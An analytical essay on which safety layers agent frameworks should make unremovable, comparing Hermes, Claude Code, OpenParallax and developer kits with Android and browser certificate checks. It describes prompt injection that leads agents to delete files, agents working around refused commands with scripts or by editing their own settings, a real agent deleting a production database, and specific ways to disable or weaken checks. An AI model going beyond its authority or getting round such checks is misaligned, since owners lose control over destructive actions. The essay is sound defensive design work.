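# Which Safety Layers AI Agent Frameworks Should Make Impossible for Developers to Remove

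## Agent frameworks, their safety layers and the people who can remove them

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a command shell, web browser, email account or payment service, so that the model's output has effects outside the conversation. The connecting software is the agent framework. It runs a loop in which the model proposes an action, the framework carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Frameworks include developer kits (SDKs), which programmers build into their own products, and ready-made agents that others can build on. Terminology varies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, divides an agent into a model, a "harness" and a "scaffold", and places human approval in the harness.

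Frameworks usually contain safety layers, which limit, check or record a model's proposed actions. A framework's makers decide which layers are on by default, which ones developers can turn off, and which stay on regardless of configuration. These choices matter because an agent can delete a folder or send a payment before anyone has read the proposed action.

### One delete command, from request to effect

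Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a software project. The agent finds a folder that looks abandoned and proposes `rm -rf ~/old-project`, which would delete it. This is an ordinary mistake. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that is asked to "organize my files" and deletes any files it considers duplicates.

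At this point the folder is still intact. The model has produced only a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and the command to run. According to Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation, the model receives the prompt and tool definitions and replies with text or tool calls, then the SDK runs the calls and returns the results to the model for its next reply. GitHub describes the part of its Copilot command-line agent that does this work as "purely mechanical". Any protection for the folder must therefore be in the framework's code or in the operating system below it.

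The first layer is the permission check, which decides, before a tool call runs, whether to allow it, refuse it or ask someone. The checkpoint is the single place in the code that every tool call must pass through for that decision. If a call can bypass the checkpoint, even strict rules won't stop it. According to Nous Research's *Security* page, the company's open-source framework, Hermes Agent, compares commands with a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion. If a command matches, by default a second language model assesses the risk. It lets low-risk commands run, refuses plainly dangerous ones and passes doubtful ones to the user, who can allow the command once, allow the pattern for the session or permanently, or refuse. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, Hermes refuses the command. Blocking an action when its check cannot be completed is called failing closed. A framework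 that ran the command without an answer would be failing open.

An agent may still find a way to carry out an action after a refusal. The model receives the rejection as the result of its tool call, and Anthropic notes that Claude then "typically attempts a different approach". It could, for example, write and run a short script that deletes the folder. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, give the example of a rule against commands that begin with `rm -rf`, which does not stop a script that performs the same deletion. This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* accordingly describes its own deny rules as a guardrail against an "honest-but-wrong agent", and directs readers who want containment to an isolated environment.

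That environment is the sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network and processes an action can reach when it runs. Where the operating system enforces it, the boundary applies to everything the command starts, so rewording the command does not get around it. The deletion fails if `old-project` lies outside the area the agent may write to, but succeeds if it lies inside. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that sandboxed commands "can still delete your working directory". A sandbox therefore gives the least protection to the files the user asked the agent to work on, which is where a permission check is useful.

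The script might also delete some old backups from a cloud storage service. That deletion takes place on another company's computers, so the local sandbox can only allow or block the connection. The key the agent presents determines what it can do there. A credential limit restricts which keys, tokens and passwords an action can use and what each of them permits, so the deletion would fail if the key could only read backups. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a runtime modelled on common framework practice, in which the main agent had one broad credential that passed unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. A hijacked agent succeeded in all four attacks the researchers tried. This is unsurprising, since the runtime lacked every control under study, but it illustrates how much a single bad tool call can do with one broad credential.

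The audit log records tool calls and permission decisions for later review. It doesn't protect the files in the folder, but it helps reviewers find out whether the user approved the deletion, an old rule allowed it, or the framework never prompted the user. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared 70 publicly available agent projects as they stood in March 2026 and concluded that "intermediate isolation is common but high-assurance audit is rare".

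None of the four layers can determine whether the user wanted the folder deleted. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents keep within their instructions, uses the same example to explain that an agent's ability to delete files in a workspace does not give it permission to delete them. Safety layers substitute for knowing what the user wanted by limiting what the agent can do or referring the decision to a person.

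### Who can change a setting

Several parties have a stake in that command, and they have very different powers over the layers in its way.

| Party | Power over the safety layers |
|---|---|
| Framework maintainer | Writes the layers, sets their starting state, decides which switches exist |
| Developer who builds on the framework | Uses any supported switch; with open code, can also edit the source |
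| Organisation that deploys the agent | Controls the machines and accounts, and sometimes settings that its developers cannot override |
| End user | Answers prompts, and uses whatever switches the others have left in reach |
| People outside (a customer whose data is in the folder, say) | None, though the damage may be theirs |
| The agent | None by right; in practice, whatever its tools can reach |

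The roles often overlap. Someone who runs Hermes on a laptop at home is developer, organisation and user at once. In a company the roles are separate, and the organisation may want to be able to overrule its developers. Anthropic, for example, gives administrators a setting that stops developers from running Claude Code with its permission prompts off. An administrator lock is a setting like this, which an organisation makes and its developers cannot override.

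End users can have surprisingly little control over safety layers. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot approved the creation of an email draft by itself even when set to "Needs approval", and they found no way to prevent this except by cutting off the tool. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, every action under a permission policy triggered an approval prompt, and they found no way to turn the prompts off. A user may therefore be unable to change a layer that a maintainer can adjust, so a claim that a layer "cannot be removed" is incomplete unless it specifies who cannot remove it.

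Neither outsiders nor the agent should change settings, but both have ways to do it. An outsider's main route is prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as instructions. For example, an outsider could write in a project file that a proper clean-up includes the backups, and the model may propose deleting them as readily as if the user had asked. Outsiders can also use settings files, which can be distributed with a project's code. A stranger's project could therefore come with permission prompts already switched off, but Anthropic says Claude Code ignores requests to bypass permissions that come from a project's own settings files.

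An agent that can edit files can also edit its own settings, either by mistake or because it follows instructions planted in text it reads. Claude Code therefore treats its configuration folder as a protected path, where a user's saved "allow" rules do not pre-approve writes. But when a user bypasses the permission prompts, writes to protected paths also run immediately, so that one choice removes both the check on the agent's actions and the protection for its settings.

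### Default, opt-out and fixed layer

A default is what the framework does when nobody has configured anything. In Hermes, for example, a second model grades dangerous commands by default. An opt-out is a supported flag, setting or environment variable that removes a layer. For example, starting Hermes with `--yolo` removes the approval prompts, so `rm -rf ~/old-project` runs without asking the user first.

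A fixed layer has no supported opt-out. Nous Research's Hermes refuses to run a short "hardline" list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the root of the filesystem or overwriting a physical disk with zeros, even under `--yolo` or after a user has clicked "allow always". The list has "no override flag", according to the documentation, so removing it means changing the source code or the surrounding system. Because the code is open, a developer could remove the list and maintain the changed copy separately, as a fork.

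Makers can also add an opt-out to a safety layer that once looked fixed. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, Claude Code still asked before deleting the filesystem root or the home directory, even with all other prompts bypassed, as "a circuit breaker against model error". By November, Anthropic had added an environment variable, with EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY in its name, that removes this prompt too.

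### What production systems ship

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the broadest count of what agent makers have built. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 widely used agent systems for coding, computer use and enterprise work, and 26 security plugins and tools. Its information on the 21 systems comes from official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports. Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the papers and systems and reconciled their schemes into five categories. One of them then coded the rest, and the other spot-checked the work. The data end in April 2026.

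Sixteen of the 21 systems let someone set scope limits on the tools, files, networks and environments the agent can access. Fifteen request approval at run time, and 14 accept written policies. In the other two categories, no system has users label data by how far to trust it, and none checks actions against the user's original request, a technique the survey calls intent anchoring.

The survey covers only mechanisms in which a human takes part, so it doesn't measure how common audit logs are. The count of 14 policy layers also overstates the industry's protections, because five of them are instructions in the model's prompt, which the model may not follow. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave. The second zero, for intent anchoring, is out of date. By November 2026 Anthropic had made a reviewing model the default in Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions.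 That model is meant to block, among other things, whatever "escalates beyond your request", which is intent anchoring under another name.

Wang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an agent's permissions. An open default allows everything until somebody locks it down; their clearest case is Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox. A partial default allows common actions and stops at risky ones, as Cursor did by editing files freely but asking before running shell commands. Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of OpenAI and Google, had closed defaults. OpenClaw had a mixed default, denying actions at the agent level but allowing tools inside its sandbox. Wang and colleagues also list Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode and Cursor's Auto-Run as open defaults, although a user has to choose them. Counting these opt-outs as defaults blurs the distinction that framework maintainers most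 need.

The survey attributes every public incident it covers to open defaults, including the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025. This evidence is suggestive at best, because public incidents are a small, self-selected sample, and comparing defaults would require figures for how many people use each system.

Maintainers can learn more from how an agent's boundaries change during a session than from where they start. Wang and colleagues found that in most of the systems, boundaries can widen during a session but cannot narrow. Each "always allow" gives the agent a permission that nothing later removes. They name only Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw as offering a real way to narrow boundaries, though elsewhere they also credit edits to Claude Code's settings. They also say that users rarely narrow a boundary even when they can, which is plausible, but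 they ran no user studies to measure it.

Hands-on testing partly supports the survey. Michael and Roesner found that once a user gave Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, the user could not revoke it during that session, and the access remained when the session was reopened later. They also rate commercial agents more favorably than the survey does, because most let users revise permissions over time, while only six of the 21 research proposals they reviewed clearly did. Hermes offers partial control. A user can remove a pattern from its permanent allowlist, but a session already running may keep approving that pattern until a restart. For the user with the untidy project, answering "always" to the first deletion prompt could mean that no second prompt ever appears, whatever the default was at installation.

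A maintainer therefore has to decide separately whether the permission check, the sandbox, the credential limit and the audit log should each be on by default. For each layer that is, the maintainer also has to decide whether anyone should be able to turn it off and, if so, who.

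## What "impossible to remove" can mean when the code is open

Many agent frameworks are open source, so anyone may copy the code, delete a safety check and run the result. Nothing the maintainer writes into the framework can stop a developer who has some time and is determined to remove a check. An obvious objection to fixed layers is therefore that leaving out the off switch only inconveniences honest users.

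But few of the people and programs that might remove a safety layer have decided to maintain a fork. Someone may paste a start-up command containing `--yolo` from a forum, or an agent may edit a settings file because of an instruction on a web page. To maintain a fork, a developer has to find the check, remove it and build the changed copy, then either repeat the removal with every update or go without the maintainers' security fixes. A fork also leaves evidence, because an auditor can compare it with the original line by line, while an option typed at a terminal may leave none.

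A maintainer can't make removal impossible, then, but can decide how much it costs and who is able to do it.

### Degrees of removal cost

In the table below, a careless developer accepts the framework's defaults, a hurried one wants to remove the layer because it is delaying today's work, and a determined one will spend days removing it. The attacker is an outsider who works through planted text or files. The entries are rules of thumb, and any of them may not hold for a particular framework, depending on its details.

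| What removal takes | Careless developer | Hurried developer | Determined developer | Agent | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary switch | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped only if the switch is out of its reach | As for the agent |
| A switch with a warning name | Stopped | Sometimes stopped | Not stopped | As for an ordinary switch | As for the agent |
| A switch only an administrator holds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped on managed machines | Stopped if it can't write to the lock | As for the agent |
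| A change to the source code | Stopped | Mostly stopped | Not stopped | Stopped if it can't write to the framework's files | As for the agent |
| A change to a system outside the framework | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if someone else runs that system | Stopped, within what the system controls | As for the agent |
| A breach of the licence | Not stopped | Rarely stopped | Stopped if it fears a lawsuit | Not stopped | Not stopped |

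An ordinary switch keeps the layer on for everyone who never looks for the setting, but a developer whose build is failing will quickly find it. A warning in the name, such as Hermes's `--yolo` or Claude Code's EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY variable, may make that developer pause the first time. But once the setting is in a shared start-up script, colleagues who run the script inherit the choice without reading the name. The warning also won't stop a model that has mistaken planted text for instructions.

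An administrator's setting can take a decision away from developers, as when a company stops its developers from turning off Claude Code's prompts. The setting applies on machines the company manages, but it doesn't affect a developer who installs another framework on a personal laptop.

How hard it is to remove a fixed layer, such as Hermes's list of catastrophic commands, depends partly on the programming language. A Python framework usually comes as readable text files, and a developer's own program can replace one of its functions at start-up with a line or two of code, without a fork. If the framework is a compiled program, the developer has to rebuild it from source. Coding agents have made both methods easier, because a developer can ask one to make the change and reapply it after each update. An agent that can write to its own framework's folder could also make the edit itself, so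 leaving out an off switch protects against the agent only if it can't change those files.

Enforcement outside the framework survives a fork. A storage service that rejects deletions from a read-only key will reject them whichever framework sends the request. NVIDIA argues for enforcing sandbox controls in the operating system because coding agents execute arbitrary code by design. Anthropic similarly suggests that high-security deployments can keep credentials behind a boundary the agent is outside of. A developer with full rights on a laptop can still remove a local sandbox, but would need a key with more permissions to get past the limits on a server that somebody else runs.

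Warning names and missing off switches make a safety layer more work to remove, but that work is shrinking as coding agents improve. Administrator locks and outside enforcement depend on authority, which a better coding agent doesn't give a developer. A maintainer who wants a layer to hold against determined developers therefore needs help from whoever runs the surrounding systems. The maintainer alone can write the framework so that it won't start when the outside protection is missing.

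### OpenParallax and its ten defences with no switch

OpenParallax, introduced in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. It has two processes. The agent process holds the language model and the conversation, and can act on the computer only by proposing tool calls. The engine process checks the proposals and carries out those that pass. Its checkpoint, called Shield, has four stages: written rules, automatic detection of known attack patterns, a second language model, and a person. Clear cases end at an early stage.

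OpenParallax's *Non-Negotiable Defenses* lists ten mechanisms that no configuration file, environment variable or command can switch off. They include Shield, a block on sensitive paths such as the folder that holds SSH keys, the audit log, and a system that labels sensitive data and checks where it flows. Developers can remove them only by modifying the source code and recompiling it. The project's main reason for this is that if users could turn a defence off, attackers could too, by planting text that passes for a user's instruction.

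One entry permanently exempts a built-in set of commands, including `git`, `npm` and `make`, from Shield, whereas the other entries are defences. Users cannot add to this set, which is sensible, but `make` runs whatever commands a project's Makefile contains.

OpenParallax makes each mechanism mandatory but lets users adjust many of its settings. Users can't remove Shield, for example, but they can choose a default, permissive or strict set of rules, pick the second language model and limit how many times a day Shield may call it. This reasonably answers the complaint that a fixed layer can't suit everyone. Someone who finds the strict rules too restrictive can loosen them and has less reason to fork the code.

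An automated test guards the split against changes by the project's own contributors. It lists 14 settings, such as `shield.enabled` and `audit.enabled`, and fails if anyone makes one of them changeable through `/config set`, the program's command for changing settings. The test is useful because a project can add a convenient switch later, as Claude Code did for its last deletion prompt.

However, the test covers only that one command. A person can still set `security.override_mode`, which is on the forbidden list, by editing the configuration file. According to OpenParallax's *Hardening Guide*, setting it to `audit` makes the data-flow checks log violations but let the actions proceed. The agent is not allowed to read or write that file. So the forbidden list stops the agent, and anyone acting through it, from changing the setting, but the machine's owner still can. This design is coherent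 as long as nobody describes the enforcement as fixed for everyone.

Adjustable parameters can also let an operator weaken a mechanism that can't be removed. Under the permissive rules, OpenParallax allows all shell commands and file operations without further evaluation, apart from a few critical paths. Shield would still process `rm -rf ~/old-project`, but would allow it. An operator can also set `fail_closed` to false, according to OpenParallax's *Shield*, although the project advises against it. Another setting turns off the pattern-matching rules. If there is also no trained classifier, that stage returns "allow", according to OpenParallax's *Tier 1*. The forbidden list includes `shield.tier1.enabled`, which would turn off the whole stage, but not the setting that turns off its rules. A maintainer who copies this design should therefore set a minimum for each parameter and test the program's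 behavior as well as checking setting names.

The agent may also be able to bypass Shield. Fokou acknowledges that Shield does not inspect the contents of scripts, so an agent could in principle use a script to edit the protected configuration file, unless another stage blocked the script from running.

The sandbox is the stated exception to the list. It surrounds the agent process and keeps the model's side of the program from acting without going through Shield. The engine runs approved tool calls outside the sandbox, with full access to the machine. According to OpenParallax's *Structural Isolation*, if the operating system lacks a suitable sandbox, the agent starts without one and logs that it is missing. On Windows, the sandbox stops the agent process from starting other programs but does not restrict its access to files or the network.

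Fokou's paper describes stricter behaviour. At start-up the agent process attempts several forbidden actions, such as reading a known file and opening an unauthorised network connection, and the system refuses to start if any of them succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with the documentation, since a Windows machine would fail that check every time. If the documentation is right, a developer can remove this "non-negotiable" layer without changing the source, by running the program on an old version of Linux. Refusing to start would prevent this, but some users would then be unable to run the program at all.

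### What the OpenParallax test measured

Fokou tested Shield without a language model. A test program sent harmful tool calls straight to the checkpoint, as if an attacker already had full control of the agent. Fokou did this because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B had refused every harmful request in earlier runs, so the results were the same with Shield on or off. Sending the calls directly is a good way to assess a fixed layer because it separates what the framework prevents from what a well-behaved model declines to attempt.

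The suite has 280 attacks in nine categories, including disguised commands, chains of harmless-looking steps and attacks on Shield itself. It also has 50 legitimate actions to measure how often Shield blocks ordinary work.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The configurations differ in their use of a classifier, a small model trained to recognise prompt injection. The strictest setting applied it to every action. The default sent seven kinds of action, such as writing files and sending email, to the second language model instead, because the classifier raised too many false alarms on them. The three attacks that got through were a deletion in a temporary folder, a web request to a plausible address and a command that prints environment variables, which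 can contain passwords. The second model judged all three harmless. It receives neither the conversation nor the user's task, which makes it harder to manipulate but less able to judge ambiguous actions.

The 36% figure matters when deciding what to make permanent. Fokou warns that users have a motive to disable a system that blocks legitimate work. A maintainer who locked OpenParallax at its strictest setting would block every attack in the suite, but would also give hurried developers a daily reason to fork the code.

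The headline results should carry much less weight because the same project wrote the attacks, the rules and the scoring. OpenParallax's *Run History* records 13 runs, with changes to the rules and the program between them. In the first run of direct tool calls, 19.2% of the attacks aimed at Shield itself succeeded, and the project then closed the gaps it found. According to OpenParallax's *Test Suite Layout*, the attack cases stayed the same from run 6 to run 9 while the rules grew tighter. This is normal engineering, and Fokou describes it openly, but the final score partly reflects rules fitted to known cases. Results on attacks that someone else wrote and kept secret until the rules were final would be much better evidence.

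The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With no false alarms in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, even if those 50 actions were typical of real work. At that rate, an agent that takes several hundred actions a day would be interrupted many times.

Some of the scoring favors Shield. An attack that Shield passes to a person counts as a success for Shield, and the test program simulates the person's answer. OpenParallax's *Threat Model* lists deceiving the human approver as an open gap. Fokou reports that a simulated human settled only one of the 280 cases, so this scoring hardly affects the overall result, but the test also provides little evidence about the last stage, human approval.

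More seriously, the published score is for a version that users no longer get. According to OpenParallax's *ML Classifier*, the project has removed the classifier from the main program, partly because it conflicted with the Linux sandbox and crashed the program. OpenParallax's *Reproducing Run-013* confirms that the classifier was on for the 98.9% result. In an earlier run with it off, the attack success rate rose from zero to 100% for disguised commands, to 96% for multi-agent attacks, and to 92% for attacks chaining several tools. The current version has more pattern rules and sends more actions to the second model, so it may do considerably better than that run, but none of the 13 runs tested it.

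Shield had no off switch throughout these changes, yet in run 6 one overly broad rule that allowed writes in the agent's workspace let more attacks through. A maintainer can guarantee that a checkpoint is present, but how well it protects depends on rules and models that change from release to release.

### The case for leaving safety to the developer

Microsoft takes nearly the opposite approach in Agent Framework, its developer kit. It calls security "a shared responsibility", in which the framework provides building blocks and the developer validates inputs, secures data flows and configures tools. By default, every tool runs without the user's approval. Developers can require approval for particular tools, and Microsoft advises considering this for tools that change data, expose sensitive information, can't be undone or affect many things at once. The kit also sets no limits on the length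 or rate of requests because, Microsoft says, reasonable limits depend on the developer's scenario.

This position has practical reasons behind it, beyond avoiding blame. Developers who use a kit write their own tools, so the kit's maintainer can't know whether a function called `cleanup` deletes a temporary file or a customer's account. An approval prompt is useless in a program that runs overnight with nobody there to answer. Even a mandatory log can do harm if it fills with personal data, so Microsoft keeps sensitive content out of its logs unless a developer chooses to include it. OpenParallax can make more protections mandatory because it is a finished agent for one person's computer, and its maker wrote the tools and knows which folders usually hold secrets.

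LangChain, another maker of developer kits, takes a similar approach with Deep Agents. Its current documentation describes a "trust the LLM" model in which the agent can do anything its tools allow. The phrase is a little misleading, since LangChain also tells developers to enforce boundaries in the tools or the sandbox instead of relying on the LLM to stay within them. But developers have to supply those boundaries themselves. The sandbox is one of several interchangeable components, called backends, and another backend runs shell commands directly on the host machine without restriction. The project invites developers to "extend, override, or replace any piece".

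The shared-responsibility argument is a strong reason to let developers decide which tool calls need approval, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether a checkpoint exists. The framework runs the loop, so it can send every call through one place without knowing what any tool does. It could also require developers to declare whether each tool needs a person's approval, and not start until they have. This would take a few minutes for developers who had already thought about approval, and it would show the others that they had a decision to make. Under Microsoft's default, a developer who hasn't thought about approval ships an agent with no permission check and may never notice.

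Responsibility also means something different to people outside the arrangement, such as a customer whose records were in the deleted folder. The customer never agreed to how Microsoft and the developer divided their duties. Knowing which of them was at fault may help the customer get compensation but won't restore the records.

Making a checkpoint permanent is harder in a developer kit than in a finished agent, though. OpenParallax, for example, also offers Shield as a separate package for other frameworks. Developers who use the package have to wrap each tool call in a function that requests a verdict from Shield, and any tool they forget to wrap goes unchecked. Shield is therefore optional in those frameworks, even though the same code is a fixed layer in OpenParallax. To avoid this, a kit's maintainer has to put the checkpoint inside the loop that executes tools, but developers who write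 their own loop will still bypass it.

### Licence terms that forbid removal

A maintainer could also try to forbid removal in the licence, the legal terms on which others may use the code. NVIDIA did this with its AI models and has since largely moved away from it. The NVIDIA (2024) Open Model License did not mention guardrails in its conditions of use. Under the April 2025 version, anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model automatically lost all rights under the licence. By October 2025, users lost their rights only if they did this "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

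The softer version is more interesting for a framework maintainer because it would let a company replace the built-in check with a better one suited to its own tools. It also leaves room for argument about what counts as "substantially similar". It covers only guardrails contained in what NVIDIA releases under the licence, so it would not protect a permission check in somebody else's agent framework.

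Newer NVIDIA terms have no such clause. The NVIDIA (2026) Open Model Agreement, a separate licence released in April, grants irrevocable rights and has no terms on guardrails. In May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would adopt OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models, for future releases in four model families. As of August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, OpenMDW-1.1 covers Nemotron 3 Ultra and every Nemotron 3.5 model, while the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano and Super keep their previous licence. Kari Briski, a vice president at NVIDIA, gave simplicity and consistency as the reasons for the move and did not mention guardrails. NVIDIA is a large company with lawyers to enforce the clause, and it chose to leave it out of its newer licences, though this does not show that the clause had failed.

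Such a clause is also hard to reconcile with open source. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition requires a licence to allow modifications and derived works, and terms that end a developer's rights for deleting a guardrail penalise one such modification. Allowing a replacement makes the restriction milder, but the licence still dictates what a modified copy must contain. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, classes the NVIDIA licence with the guardrail clause as "Proprietary Free", and its December 2025 entry, *NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License*, as "Permissive". These labels are consistent with this reading, though they are not rulings by the Open Source Initiative. A maintainer who wants to call a framework open source should expect to give up any ban on removing its safety layers.

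Trademarks offer a modest alternative. Shield's Python package is available under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone change and redistribute the code but gives them no general right to use the project's name. A maintainer who owns the name can therefore object if someone removes the fixed layers and publishes the fork under the original name. This doesn't protect the person who runs the fork, but it gives customers and auditors a reason to ask whether a product is the original or a changed copy.

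## What happened when earlier software fixed its safety checks or let developers remove them

Agent frameworks are only a few years old, so there is little evidence of how developers respond to fixed or removable safety layers. Makers of phones, browsers, programming languages and factory machines have had to choose between the two for much longer. In some cases researchers counted how people responded, and some makers later changed their minds.

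### Certificate checks in Android apps

When a phone app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that identifies its owner. The app should check that the certificate names the right server and was signed by a recognised authority. Without that check, someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi can pose as a bank, and the app will send the user's password to the impostor, even though the connection is encrypted. Android makes the check by default, but developers can replace it with their own code.

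Many developers replaced the certificate check with code that checked almost nothing. In *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (2013), Fahl, Harbach and colleagues recount their 2012 study of 13,500 popular free Android apps, in which they found 1,074 with code that accepted any certificate, or any other site's certificate. In 2013 they attacked the connections of iPhone apps, and 98 of the 697 that sent encrypted traffic leaked sensitive information. Apple reviews iPhone apps before it sells them, but its review had not solved the problem.

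To find out why, the researchers wrote to 78 developers of vulnerable apps, and 14 agreed to an interview. Five had turned the check off because their test server had only a home-made certificate, then forgot to turn it back on before release. Others had pasted in code from a forum to get rid of an error message. One developer made the app accept every certificate for all users because some wanted to connect to blogs with home-made certificates and Android had no built-in warning to show them. Fourteen volunteers can't show how common each reason is, but few of these reasons involve a deliberate decision to go without the protection.

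For some developers, a library or framework had turned the check off. MKNetworkKit, a networking library for iPhone apps, left it off by default, as did the iPhone version of Titanium, a kit for writing apps in JavaScript. PhoneGap, a similar kit, disabled it on both iPhones and Android. From the two kits' own statistics, Fahl and colleagues estimated that this could affect more than 30,000 Titanium apps and 23,000 PhoneGap apps. *The most dangerous code in the world* (2012), by Georgiev and colleagues, describes the same problem in other shared software, where one fault left every application built on it open to interception. These cases are the closest to agent frameworks, because a few maintainers made the choice for thousands of developers, many of whom never knew there was one.

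Telling developers about the fault led only some of them to fix it. Three months after the researchers notified all 78 developers, 21 had fixed it, 51 had not, and six apps were no longer available. The 51 included five of the 14 developers who had given interviews and whom the researchers had offered help.

Fahl and colleagues concluded that training developers would not solve the problem. They proposed moving the check into the operating system, where an app's code could not replace it. Developers would declare any special needs in a configuration file. For testing, developers could turn the check off for one app on their own phone, so forgetting to turn it back on would not affect anyone else.

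The researchers expected developers to break this system too if it lacked something they needed, so they looked for such needs in the 13,500 apps. Of 3,464 custom checks, 3,361 accepted every certificate or checked only the expiry date. The other 103 made the check stricter or logged its results, and the new design could do both. Forcing the check would also have broken very little, because 97.1% of the servers that the vulnerable apps contacted had valid certificates. Few maintainers will have evidence this good for making a layer impossible to remove, but they can still collect people's reasons for removing it and provide a supported alternative for each legitimate one.

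### What developers did with Android's declared opt-out

Google adopted part of this approach. Android 7, released in 2016, introduced a configuration file in which developers declare how their app treats certificates. The file's separate section for testing has no effect in apps published on Google Play. Two years later, Android 9 began to block unencrypted connections unless the developer declared an exception. But developers could still write their own certificate check, and in some cases that code overrode the file.

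Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, examined 1,335,322 free apps. They found custom configuration files in 99,212 of them, and 88.87% of those files weakened Android's defaults, mostly by allowing unencrypted connections again. Developers who are happy with the defaults don't need a file, so the share of all apps in the study that weakened them is much lower, at less than 7%.

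However, the file was one of two ways an app could declare that it allowed unencrypted connections. The other was an older one-line setting that allowed them for every server. Among the 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later, 84,060 allowed them in the file and 174,369 used the older setting. Even if some apps did both, more than 40% had opted out of the safer default for at least some servers.

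Some of these exceptions were unnecessary. In 8,935 apps, the developer had made an exception for a server that also supported encryption. Another 1,609 apps contained a snippet that allowed unencrypted connections everywhere. It came from the documentation of MoPub, an advertising library, and still included the placeholder address `example.com`. Other exceptions were harmless, such as those for a phone's connections to itself.

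Oltrogge and colleagues watched the traffic of 20 randomly chosen apps that had these exceptions and found that 13 sent user data unencrypted. They also tested 20 apps that were likely to handle sensitive data. Eleven used unencrypted connections, and all eleven exposed login details.

The testing section seems to have worked better. Developers used it in 10,085 apps, and the researchers found only 41 apps that shipped with a traffic-inspection tool's certificate in their live settings. They could identify only well-known tools, so the true number is probably higher. Still, a test mode that can't reach the public is a sensible way to address the forgetfulness that developers described in the 2013 interviews.

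Custom code, the old route, remained a problem. An automated scan of 15,000 apps found faulty certificate checks in 5,511 (36.7%). The scan didn't show whether the faulty code ever ran, and the 2012 study used a different tool, so the two results don't establish a trend. Google had announced in 2016 and 2017 that Google Play would block apps with such code. When Oltrogge and colleagues submitted 18 test versions with known faults, Google Play rejected only two.

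The declared opt-out did make removal much easier to measure. The researchers could read a file in a known place and list exactly which protections each developer had weakened. For custom code, they had to run a scanner on a sample, and its results were uncertain. A framework that keeps all its opt-outs in one declared file would give auditors the same advantage, as long as developers have no undeclared way to remove protections.

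Agent developers also want to get failing builds working and copy commands from forums, and other people often bear the harm. But a certificate is either valid or not, and an honest server can nearly always obtain a valid one. No comparable test can show whether an agent should delete `~/old-project`, so a mandatory permission check with strict rules would block far more legitimate work than a mandatory certificate check. This precedent supports making the permission check mandatory more than it supports stopping developers from changing its rules.

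A phone operating system such as Android sits below the app and can overrule it, whereas an agent framework is usually part of the developer's own program. A framework that copies Android's design will therefore have weaker checks unless the operating system or an outside service helps enforce them.

### Browsers that refuse to connect

Web browsers check certificates too, but for a long time they let users continue past the warning when a check failed. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how often people continued past browser warnings, using statistics that some Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to share. The data covered more than 25 million warnings of several kinds. Users of Chrome's ordinary release continued past 70.2% of certificate warnings. Users of Firefox's beta version continued past 33.0%, though that sample was far smaller.

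These users continued past only 7% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing sites, which are almost always correct. Certificate warnings often result from a badly configured server rather than an attack, so continuing past them may often have been the right decision. Akhawe and Felt could not separate false alarms from attacks, so their figures don't show how many people were harmed. The figures do suggest that people take a warning more seriously when it is usually right, although the warnings also differed in design.

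Better design also helps. SecurityWeek reports that Google rewrote Chrome's certificate warning in short, plain language, made the "Back to safety" button stand out and hid the link for continuing under "Advanced". The share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%, although they hardly understood it any better.

*HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, Jackson and Barth, 2012) sets out a standard that lets websites remove the user's choice to continue past a certificate error. A bank's website, for example, can instruct browsers to use only secure connections to it for the next 90 days. During that time, a browser that follows the standard must end the connection if it finds any certificate error. The standard also advises browser makers to offer "no user recourse", which means no button for continuing.

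The site makes this decision, so the choice belongs to an organisation that knows whether its certificates are in order and has accounts to protect. Other sites keep the ordinary warning. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Chrome had a built-in list of sites that used HSTS or accepted only particular certificates. Akhawe and Felt estimated that the difference in non-bypassable warnings explains at most 15 of the 37 percentage points separating Chrome's click-through rate from Firefox's.

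HSTS also works for companies that issue their own certificates for internal sites. Browsers would normally reject these certificates, and HSTS would leave employees no way to continue. The standard gives companies no switch to turn the check off, so a company installs its own signing certificate on employees' machines, and the check then passes. This changes what the check accepts while leaving it on. An agent framework could do the same by letting an administrator add a company's internal tools to an approved list.

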